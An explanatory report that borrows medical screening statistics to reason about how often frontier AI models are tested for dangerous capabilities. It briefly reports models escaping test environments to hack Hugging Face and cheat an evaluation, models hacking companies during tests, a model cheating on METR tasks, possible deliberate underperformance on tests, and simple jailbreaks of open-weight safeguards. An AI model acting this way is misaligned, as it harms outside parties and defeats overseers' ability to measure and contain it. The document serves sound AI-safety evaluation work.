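# How long dangerous AI capabilities stay detectable, and how often to test for them

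## Dangerous-capability tests and the basic ideas of medical screening

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. Developers of the most advanced models typically run these tests during training and before a release, and sometimes again afterwards. Between those times, either nobody checks for dangerous capabilities or the checks use different methods, so a capability can grow from barely detectable to dangerous before the next test. A model can also go into use before anyone has acted on a worrying result.

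Doctors who screen apparently healthy people for cancer face the same difficulty. A tumour too small to find at one appointment may cause symptoms before the next. Statisticians have spent decades working out how often to screen and which tumours a given schedule tends to miss. Their terms and formulas apply fairly well to AI models, with some exceptions that affect how much we can trust the answers.

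### What the tests measure and what follows from them

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill doesn't always meet this standard. A fluent lecture on virology may not weaken any constraint, whereas telling a beginner why a culture keeps dying removes an obstacle.

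Testers measure dangerous capabilities in several ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which itself evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do with a model than without it. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how well the model answered a public set of biology questions.

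A test score depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model. Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to show its full ability in a test, by prompting, tools or extra training. AI companies run many of the tests themselves. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the outside evaluators as a handful of specialised organisations, mostly non-governmental, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. Outside evaluators often get little time for elicitation, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) links short access periods to shallow elicitation and low confidence in the results.

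A developer's *frontier safety framework* is its published policy on which capabilities it tests for, when it tests, and how it responds if it finds them. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one. Most of the policies set a *danger threshold*, the capability level at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards (each company has its own term for it). If tests show that a model is close to that level, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and restricts what users can get from it. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

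If the first warning came only when a model reached the danger threshold, developers would have no time to prepare. They can therefore set an *alert threshold*, a lower test result at which a model may reach the danger threshold before the next test. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for "early warning evaluations" of how close a model is to one of the company's critical levels.

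*Deployment* means putting a model to use. It is external when outside users get access to the model, and internal when the company uses it on its own code or research. Internal deployment usually comes first, so a test schedule based only on the public release may leave weeks or months of internal use not covered by any test.

### Screening, with breast cancer as the example

The British health service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. *Review of sojourn time calculation models used in breast cancer screening* (Cheung, Hutton and Brettschneider, 2017) describes a tumour's development as a timeline that starts at *onset*, when cells first turn cancerous. At first the tumour is too small to show on a mammogram. It then becomes visible to screening, but the woman has not yet noticed anything. Later she finds a lump, sees a doctor and gets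 a diagnosis. Screening can bring that diagnosis forward only if it takes place after the tumour becomes visible on a mammogram and before symptoms lead to a diagnosis.

The length of this phase is the *sojourn time*. Write $t_s$ for the date when screening could first find the tumour, $t_1$ for the date when a screen does find it, and $t_c$ for the date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Then

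$$\text{sojourn time} = t_c - t_s, \qquad \text{lead time} = t_c - t_1.$$

The *lead time* is the head start that screening gives, and it cannot exceed the sojourn time. Some authors end the sojourn time at the first noticeable symptom instead of at diagnosis, and *Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs*, a chapter in the textbook *Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine* (2003), calls the entire phase the "lead time".

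Mao, Nyström and Jonsson (2020), in *Breast cancer screening with mammography in women aged 40–49 years*, used an average sojourn time of 2.4 years, about 29 months, for Swedish women in their forties. They then simulated a screen every 21 months that finds 70% of the tumours present. Tumours found by screening had an average lead time of 16.9 months, so they had already been visible for about a year on average. (A tumour that no screen finds has a lead time of zero.) For British women aged 50 to 69, *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* uses a mean sojourn time of about 4 years, so a longer interval can work there. If the sojourn time is very short, even frequent screening does little to advance the diagnosis, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting semi-Markov mixture models of cancer latency* (2024).

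*Sensitivity* is the probability that screening finds a tumour that is present. Cheung and colleagues point out that most studies of sojourn time use the word for the mammogram alone, although their data cover the whole process from image to biopsy. If a radiologist sees a shadow but follow-up tests wrongly rule out cancer, the tumour still goes undiagnosed.

An *interval cancer* is a cancer found between two screens, and it can arise in two ways. Cheung and colleagues describe two women who each find a lump six months after a clean screen. The first had a visible tumour that the screening process missed, so a more sensitive process would have helped her. The second had a tumour that was not yet visible, or no tumour at all, so only an earlier next appointment could have helped. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström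 and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. It found 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists read the images in the standard way and 1.55 when they had AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and 80.5% with AI support.

Two biases can make a screening programme look better than it is. Lead-time bias is the false impression that screening lengthens life when it only makes the diagnosis earlier. In an example from the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, a man dies of lung cancer at 70 whether doctors find it when he is 67 or 60, but he counts as a five-year survivor only if they find it at 60. Length bias arises because periodic testing is more likely to find cases that develop slowly. Catalog of Bias' *Length time bias* illustrates this with long and short bars, where a line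 marking a single screening date crosses the long bars more often.

### From tumours to AI models

For AI, the phase to measure is the *detectable window*, which runs from when a test could first give warning of a dangerous capability until a model with that capability is in use. The table pairs the other terms with their counterparts.

| Screening term | Counterpart in AI testing | Where the match is loose |
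|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first model, or partly trained version of one, with any trace of the capability | Nobody can date it precisely in either field |
| Tumour becomes visible to screening | A test could first give warning, so the detectable window opens | Developers choose the alert threshold and can lower it |
| Symptoms lead to a diagnosis | Deployment (internal or external) of a model with the capability, which closes the window | The company picks the date, and nobody need notice any harm |
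| Sojourn time | Length of the detectable window | It depends on release decisions as well as on the capability |
| Screening interval | Test interval: the time between two successive rounds of the same test | A new model often prompts a test, whatever the calendar |
| Sensitivity | The probability that a test gives warning when the capability is in the detectable window | It depends heavily on elicitation |
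| Lead time | The time between detection and the end of the detectable window | A developer can lengthen it by holding a model back |
| Time from screen to treatment | Response time: from running the test until staff have analysed the result and safeguards work | Surgery removes a tumour; safeguards usually leave the capability in place |
| Interval cancer | Interval case: a dangerous capability that comes to light through use or an incident, after one test missed it or before the next was due | Some cases may never come to light |
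| Lead-time bias | Mistaking an earlier warning for a better outcome | AI has no survival statistics to distort |
| Length bias | The over-representation of slowly developing capabilities among those that periodic tests find | There are few cases in which to observe it |

A tumour's detectable phase depends on the test used to find it. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* states that this phase is not a biological entity distinct from the screening technology, and Geurts, Aarts and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, associate tests that pick up earlier stages with longer phases. The same applies to dangerous capabilities in AI models. If a developer builds a test that detects the early steps towards a capability, the detectable phase starts sooner, even though the model has not changed.

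Response time deserves more attention in AI than in breast screening. Cheung and colleagues report a median of 17 days between screening and diagnosis in Britain, which is short compared with a sojourn time of years. If a dangerous AI capability has a detectable window of only a few months, the weeks a company spends analysing results and building safeguards can use up much of it. A warning comes in time only if the lead time is at least as long as the response time, with both counted from the day of the test.

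The comparison is weakest on the number of cases. A screening trial can enrol a hundred thousand women and count the results. A dangerous capability appears in only a few lines of models, and each line first crosses a given danger threshold only once. So a sensitivity of 70% is a frequency in mammography, but for an AI test it is closer to a degree of confidence about one or a few events. Screening formulas also usually assume that one woman's result is independent of another's. But AI developers share methods and test designs, so a blind spot in one company's tests may well exist in the others' too.

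A tumour grows in one body, whereas AI capabilities mostly arrive with new models or later stages of training, though better tools and prompting can also raise what an existing model achieves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alert threshold on a hacking test is a score of 40% and the danger threshold is 60%. The old model scores 35% and its successor 65%, so no finished model has scored between the two thresholds. The detection window runs only from the day a partly trained version of the successor could have scored 40% until the day the finished model goes into use, and it is nearly over by the time a developer who tests only finished models runs the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a related criticism of schedules that wait for a noticeable jump in capability: by then the jump may be more than safeguards can cope with, so testing at regular intervals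 is safer.

Because capabilities grow from one model to the next, calendar time may also be a poor basis for scheduling tests. Some schedules could instead use *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A common measure of ability itself is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%.

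Unlike a doctor, a developer can also postpone the end of the window by holding the model back. If a test gives warning six weeks before the planned external deployment and safeguards need ten weeks (again invented figures), a four-week delay leaves enough time to put them in place. This is a large advantage over medicine, but holding back a public release doesn't address internal use that has already begun, and a rival with a similar model can still go ahead.

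Missed cases are harder to count in AI than in medicine. A growing breast tumour that screening misses will usually cause symptoms, and cancer registries record it. A dangerous capability may be in use for a long time before anyone notices. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. This is perhaps more a safeguard failure than a new capability, but it came to light in the way an interval case does. Databases of AI incidents collect such events selectively because an event must be visible enough for someone to report it, as Tempest-Walters (2025) observes in *Toward AI epidemiology*. Jiang and Colditz (2026) add in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* that rates cannot be calculated from incident reports without a defined population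 at risk. Unlike a tumour, a model that detects a test can also underperform on purpose, a possibility that Kaur (2026) takes seriously in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

AI researchers have already borrowed from areas of medicine other than screening. Jiang and Colditz followed 200 AI agents through a series of tasks to learn which habits precede trouble, much as epidemiologists follow a cohort of nurses. Tempest-Walters proposes monitoring AI outputs across whole institutions, and Kaur uses the logic of drug trials to calculate how much a clean test result proves. The closest formal work is by Bova and colleagues, who model test sensitivity and the lag before tests detect that a threshold has been crossed. Neither their paper nor Bova's follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (2025), uses screening theory. Nobody appears to have published an analysis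 of dangerous-capability tests that uses sojourn time and length bias. The calculations that follow apply established screening formulas to AI and are not published results about AI.

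## Deciding when the detectable window opens and closes

The screening formulas require an opening date and a closing date for the window. For an AI capability, testers have to choose both dates, and their choice can make the window several times longer or shorter.

Cyberattack ability is a convenient example because it has the best public record. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel, then built working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). This example sets the danger threshold at roughly that level, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help.

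### The opening: a test that registers partial ability

An alert needs a test that measures partial progress, because every model would fail a pass-or-fail test of that ability until one had the full capability.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two kinds of test that can measure partial progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technical person with little security experience to problems for an expert with more than ten years of it. It also describes "ranges", which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts how many steps a model completes on average, so the result shows progress even if the model gets only a third of the way. *Frontier Capability Assessments*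 (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that some developers have begun to explore partial credit on hard tasks as an early signal.

Suppose a tester sets the alert threshold at 16 of the 32 steps (an illustrative figure). The window then opens on the first day that any model, even a partly trained one, could have completed 16 steps with good elicitation. That may be well before anyone runs the test. If a developer keeps its old checkpoints (versions saved during training), it can test them later to find out how long the warning had been available.

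Two reasonable tests can give different opening dates. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, but on the range it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. An alert based on the short tasks could therefore have gone off before one based on the range. AISI puts less weight on the range result, partly because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It can also be unclear why a model stalls halfway through a range, since it may lack the hacking skill for one step or may have trouble keeping track of long jobs.

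The better test for an alert is the one whose scores change first, provided that the change tends to precede the dangerous ability. A very low alert threshold opens the window sooner, but if nearly every new model sets it off, staff will stop treating it as a warning. A test also can't give early warning of further gains once a model reaches the maximum score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release announcement for the model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing.

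### Four dates that could close it

*First internal use* is the earliest date that a developer controls. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. They say Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement.

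A model that can hack can already endanger outsiders during this period. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during separate tests. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic was running Claude without the monitoring it uses on public versions. So "use" has to include test runs, unless the developer has good reason to trust that the test environment will contain the model.

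*External release* is a suitable point to close the window for dangers that depend on many people having access. The Frontier Model Forum argues that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide deployment, so developers can deal with it closer to release. But developers often release models in stages. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The window closes on 13 October if the concern is one malicious user among millions, but on 30 September if a partner could leak or misuse the model.

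*Theft* of the weights is harder to use, because testers can't schedule around a date that nobody knows in advance and the victim may never learn. It can also happen before any deployment. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about capabilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries, who might get at the weights during training. Because theft is possible, security has to be in place before a model reaches the danger threshold, whether or not anyone is using the model.

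The last date is when *an open-weight model matches the capability*. Anyone can download such a model's weights, so the first developer's safeguards no longer limit who has the capability. The open-weight model's own safeguards may not hold either. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used the same model to attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. For about $1,000 of computing, it worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

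Recent estimates put open-weight models about three to seven months behind the best closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months before. AISI put the cyber gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Gaps in general ability look shorter. Epoch AI, where Barry works, gives an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

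Anyone using these numbers to decide when the window closes should check what they measure. Raschka's 93-day gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release, but the window closed when the weights came out, so 64 is the relevant figure. The same correction shortens the cyber estimate from six or seven months to about four. GLM-5.3, released in August, scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, as Mantell and Stewart report it. The first closed models above that level, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), date from April. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a more precise figure would be misleading.

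On the other hand, all these estimates start from the first closed model that the public could use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that counts from its own first internal detection therefore has somewhat longer than these estimates indicate.

The next table puts the four dates on one invented timeline. The window opens in week 0, internal use starts in week 8, and external release follows six weeks later. The open-weight match comes four to seven months after release.

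| Event that closes the window | Weeks after opening | Who can postpone it | What has to work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Unknown, possibly before week 8 | Nobody reliably, though good security makes it less likely | Security around the weights |
| First internal use | 8 | The developer | Containment and monitoring inside the company |
| External release | 14 | The developer | Refusals, filters and checks on users |
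| Open-weight match | About 31 to 44 | Only the open-weight developer | Patched software and other defences outside the company |

The same capability has a window of 8 weeks or 44, depending on which event closes it. One way to choose the event, using the right-hand column, is to identify the safeguard the warning is meant to trigger and take the date by which that safeguard must work. For cyberattack ability at a company with closed models, first internal use seems the right default, given the Hugging Face break-in. For a model that coaches novices in biology, external release is easier to defend. The open-weight date matters most to governments and people who maintain software. If an open-weight developer's own model is the first to cross the threshold, the events in the last two rows of the table happen on the same day, and nobody can recall the model afterwards.

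### Why not simply test every model before release?

A critic could reject this whole approach because a model's weights don't change on their own. A new capability arrives with a new model, rather than growing unnoticed like a tumour. If a developer tests each model before release, and holds back any that fails until safeguards work, no dangerous capability can reach users between two tests. On this view, testing before each release makes a fixed schedule unnecessary.

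Much of this is right. When the main danger is outsiders misusing a closed model, a strict pre-release test that can actually delay the release probably reduces risk more than quarterly testing would. But a pre-release test still misses several risks.

The most obvious is use inside the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during "prerelease testing", the company's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Internal use is now routine enough to have its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, whom Gioino quotes, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". A developer can address this by requiring safety tests before internal use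 begins. That is an improvement, but testing a model still means running it, and the break-ins happened during tests.

Moving the gate earlier also means testing during training, when there is no single finished model to test. A checkpoint may already have the capability weeks before the final version exists. Checkpoints are hard to test, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a raw model for its tasks. It describes developers who instead monitor easily measured indicators throughout training and look more closely when one jumps. This is periodic testing, so developers again have to decide how often to test, a decision the gate was meant to remove. Near release, the problem is that the model may still be changing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability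 Evaluations* points out that if outside evaluators get a month with a model, the developer may change it so much in that time that they have tested a different model.

Companies also consider some updates too small for a full retest. The Frontier Model Forum describes lighter assessment for models that show only incremental improvement. This makes sense for any single update, but updates arrive quickly. After the Astra system card of 3 September 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. That is one new safety document every 25 days on average. OpenAI did run safety tests for these releases, so they illustrate only the pace of updates.

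Suppose a company uses the invented hacking test from the previous section, with its alert threshold at 40% and its danger threshold at 60%, and retests only when it expects a gain of at least five points. Six updates of four points each would raise a model's score from 38% to 62%, past both thresholds, without a single retest. At one update every 25 days, this would take five months.

Finally, a model can become more capable after release even if its weights stay the same. The classic evidence is a 2023 review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as additions such as better prompting, access to tools and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model plan and work through many steps. Most of the additions were worth more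 than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. They were also cheap, and people outside the company could build them.

Newer evidence points the same way but is less exact. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models for offensive hacking, and its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that evaluating a model in isolation "materially understates the risk", because the danger lies in the model together with its tools and its freedom to act. (Booz Allen also calls for more spending on cyber operations, a service it sells.) On the day OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated the software through which its models operate a computer. It reports that the two together finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its previous model did. That figure combines the effects of the model and the software, and it measures speed at harmless tasks, so it is weak evidence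 about hacking. The example does show that tools have their own release dates, so testing only once per model won't catch an improvement in the tools six months later.

A pre-release test can also fail to give a clear result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend instead. Outside testers also don't get to test every model before release. Kelly's (2026) *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according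 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

So the gate is best seen as one indispensable test in a schedule. Its remaining weakness is that any warning comes when the release date is already close. How much that matters depends on how fast a company can respond.

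### How long a response takes

Response time is the time it takes to run the test, analyse the result, decide what to do and get safeguards working. Companies publish a fair amount about the first step but very little about the last two.

Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Closer tests of a model near a threshold, including technical analysis and expert review, take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying.

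*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the best collection of dates for testing by outside evaluators. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. AISI had three working days to test Opus 4.6 and eight days to test its predecessor. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three weeks with GPT-5. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

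These periods are short by current standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and *Expanding External Access* found no company that had given outside evaluators more. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

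Developers don't seem to publish how long the decision itself takes, but the GPT-5 timeline gives a hint. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left OpenAI six days to weigh METR's findings and act on them, which was enough because the findings required no new safeguards, or at least none that delayed the release.

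Evidence on how long safeguards take to build is thin and comes from two cases. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused Astra for triggering safety protocols about a month before the September release. *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to everyone, with safeguards, about two months after Mythos Preview's restricted launch in April. Neither company started from nothing, and some of the time surely went on other work. A company that had never built such safeguards would presumably need longer.

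The following sums use those figures where they exist. The entries for analysis and decision are assumptions.

| Stage | Fast case (weeks) | Slow case (weeks) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test | 1 | 4 | A typical short outside test; the EU's 20 business days |
| Analysis | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Decision | 1 | 2 | Assumed; the fast case is close to the six days for GPT-5 |
| Working safeguards | 4 | 9 | The Astra pause; the Mythos-class release |
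| Total response time | 7 | 17 | |

### When a warning comes too late

Let $W$ be the length of the window, $R$ the response time, and $u$ the time from the opening of the window to the start of the test that gives warning. The lead time is then $W - u$, and the requirement that it be no shorter than the response time becomes

$$W - u \ge R, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad u \le W - R.$$

Testing is useful only in the first $W - R$ weeks of the window. On the invented timeline above, if the window closes at first internal use in week 8 and a fast response takes 7 weeks, the test has to start within one week of the opening. If the window closes at external release in week 14, the developer has seven weeks to start the test. A slow response of 17 weeks is longer than either window, so even daily testing with a perfect test would not get safeguards ready by the planned date.

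A later detection still gives the company information, but the capability goes into use before safeguards are ready. If the test starts four weeks before the model goes into use and the response takes seven weeks, people will use the model for three weeks without working safeguards, unless the company delays its use. For internal use or a closed release, those three weeks may pass without harm, and the safeguards will do some good afterwards. They won't help after theft or an open-weight release, because the company can't add them to copies it doesn't control.

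Companies do sometimes wait, as OpenAI's pause shows, but waiting costs them money. They can also shorten $R$ by doing part of the work before any warning arrives. The Frontier Model Forum mentions developers who first put in place safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, then finish the detailed testing during a limited deployment. Crude safeguards are also faster to build than precise ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it gave the filters on hacking requests a wide safety margin while it continued to improve them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the filters block some harmless work as a result.

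## Estimating how long the window lasts

Once a company has chosen its thresholds and the event that closes the window, it still has to estimate how long the window lasts. Cancer researchers can't observe the equivalent time directly either, because doctors don't leave a tumour found on a mammogram untreated to see when symptoms start.

### How cancer researchers estimate the sojourn time

The oldest method needs only two numbers. The first round of a screening programme finds the detectable tumours that have built up in a population, and their number is the *prevalence*. The *incidence* is how many people a year would get a diagnosis without screening. If both are steady, then

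$$\text{mean sojourn time} = \frac{\text{prevalence at first screening}}{\text{incidence per year}}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first screening round finds 6 tumours per 1,000 women, and that 3 women per 1,000 would be diagnosed each year without screening. Dividing 6 by 3 gives a mean sojourn time of two years, assuming the test finds every tumour. If it finds only 75% of them, the real prevalence is 8 per 1,000 and the mean rises to two years and eight months.

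Other methods also use interval cancers. Doctors treat the tumours that a screen finds, so few women get a diagnosis just after it, and the rate then climbs back to normal as new tumours grow. The shorter the sojourn time, the faster it climbs. A common model gives sojourn times an exponential distribution with mean $m$ and the test a sensitivity $S$. The rate of interval cancers $t$ years after a screen, as a share of the normal rate, is then

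$$1 - S\,e^{-t/m}.$$

If tumours stay detectable for two years on average and the test has a sensitivity of 80%, the rate of cases one year after the screen is about half the normal rate. A mean of four years and a sensitivity of 62% also give about half. The difference becomes clear only later. After two years, the rate is 71% of normal under the first explanation and 62% under the second. With few cases, a statistician may be unable to tell slow tumours and a poor test from faster tumours and a better test.

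The systematic review by Geurts and colleagues shows how much estimates can vary with the method used. They found 34 estimation methods of five general types. Thirteen studies used the same American breast-screening trial. The prevalence method gave sojourn times of 1.3 to 1.8 years, and the others gave 1.2 to 3.0 years, with sensitivities from 59% to 90%. (The review's abstract gives 2 to 7 years for this trial, which doesn't match its results section.) For a French bowel-cancer programme, the prevalence method gave two years and a sensitivity of 75%, while two other methods gave around five years and 50%. Geurts and colleagues prefer formal statistical models to the simple ratio, but still advise using several methods because none is perfect.

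Neither approach works for AI, because both need many cases and a dangerous capability has no yearly incidence. Even with more cases, length bias would distort an estimate based on the ones that tests happened to catch. Testers can instead use the capability's growth rate. The equivalent for cancer is the time a tumour takes to double in volume, which researchers can seldom measure because surgeons remove tumours after diagnosis. AI testers can measure growth more easily because they can test an old model again years later, provided somebody still runs it.

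### A formula based on doubling times

Suppose that ability on some scale doubles every $d$ months. Getting from the alert threshold $A$ to the danger threshold $D$ takes $\log_2(D/A)$ doublings, so the window lasts

$$W = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{A}\right).$$

If the alert threshold is a time horizon of 4 hours and the danger threshold is 16 hours (both numbers are invented), the time horizon must double twice to get from one to the other. The window lasts 14 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, 8 months if it doubles every four, and 4 months if it doubles every two.

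Lowering the alert threshold lengthens the window slowly, because each halving adds only one doubling time. If ability doubles every two months, a developer who wants 14 months of warning must set the threshold 128 times below the dangerous level. If that level is 16 hours, the threshold would be seven and a half minutes, which leading models had passed by early 2025 at the latest.

The formula assumes that the doubling time is constant, that a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale, and that progress is smooth. All three assumptions are doubtful to some degree. A smaller problem is that published trends usually go by release date, so a developer who closes the window at first internal use should subtract the weeks between internal use and release.

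### Measured growth rates

METR's time horizons are the obvious source for a value of $d$. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the time people took. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

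In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The next table shows the formula's results for METR's doubling times with a fourfold margin.

| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Window with a fourfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | About 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 (interval 107 to 161) | About 9 months (7 to 11) |
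| Since 2024 | 89 | About 6 months |

The choice of starting year changes the window by a factor of two, and the choice of tasks also affects it. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. These point estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end the horizon barely grew, and at the high end it doubled about every three weeks, so two models are too few to estimate $d$.

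*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

Such an error often leaves the window's length unchanged, because it multiplies both thresholds, but it still shifts the date the window opens. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling a developer could have the right duration and still misjudge the opening date by about five months. The error also changes the window's length when the danger threshold comes from outside the test, for instance from security experts' view of how long a real intrusion takes. An intended fourfold margin could then be anywhere from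 1.7-fold to 9.2-fold, and the window could last anywhere from three and a half months to nearly 14.

METR also regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its January task set, which had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, extends the range. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. A developer worried about capabilities other than coding can't safely assume that they have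 the same doubling time.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as those Google reported. If this ratio were constant, it would cancel out of the formula. But Naam also finds that it is growing, which would mean that ability in messy real work doubles more slowly than benchmarks indicate. That is a reason to expect longer windows for such work. The reason is probably weaker for hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack succeeded.

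In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold margin would last 16 months. That is too long to plan on now, because the estimate predates Mythos Preview and later models. Newer growth rates are hard to get from public tests because models reach the top score so quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

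### What pretraining loss adds

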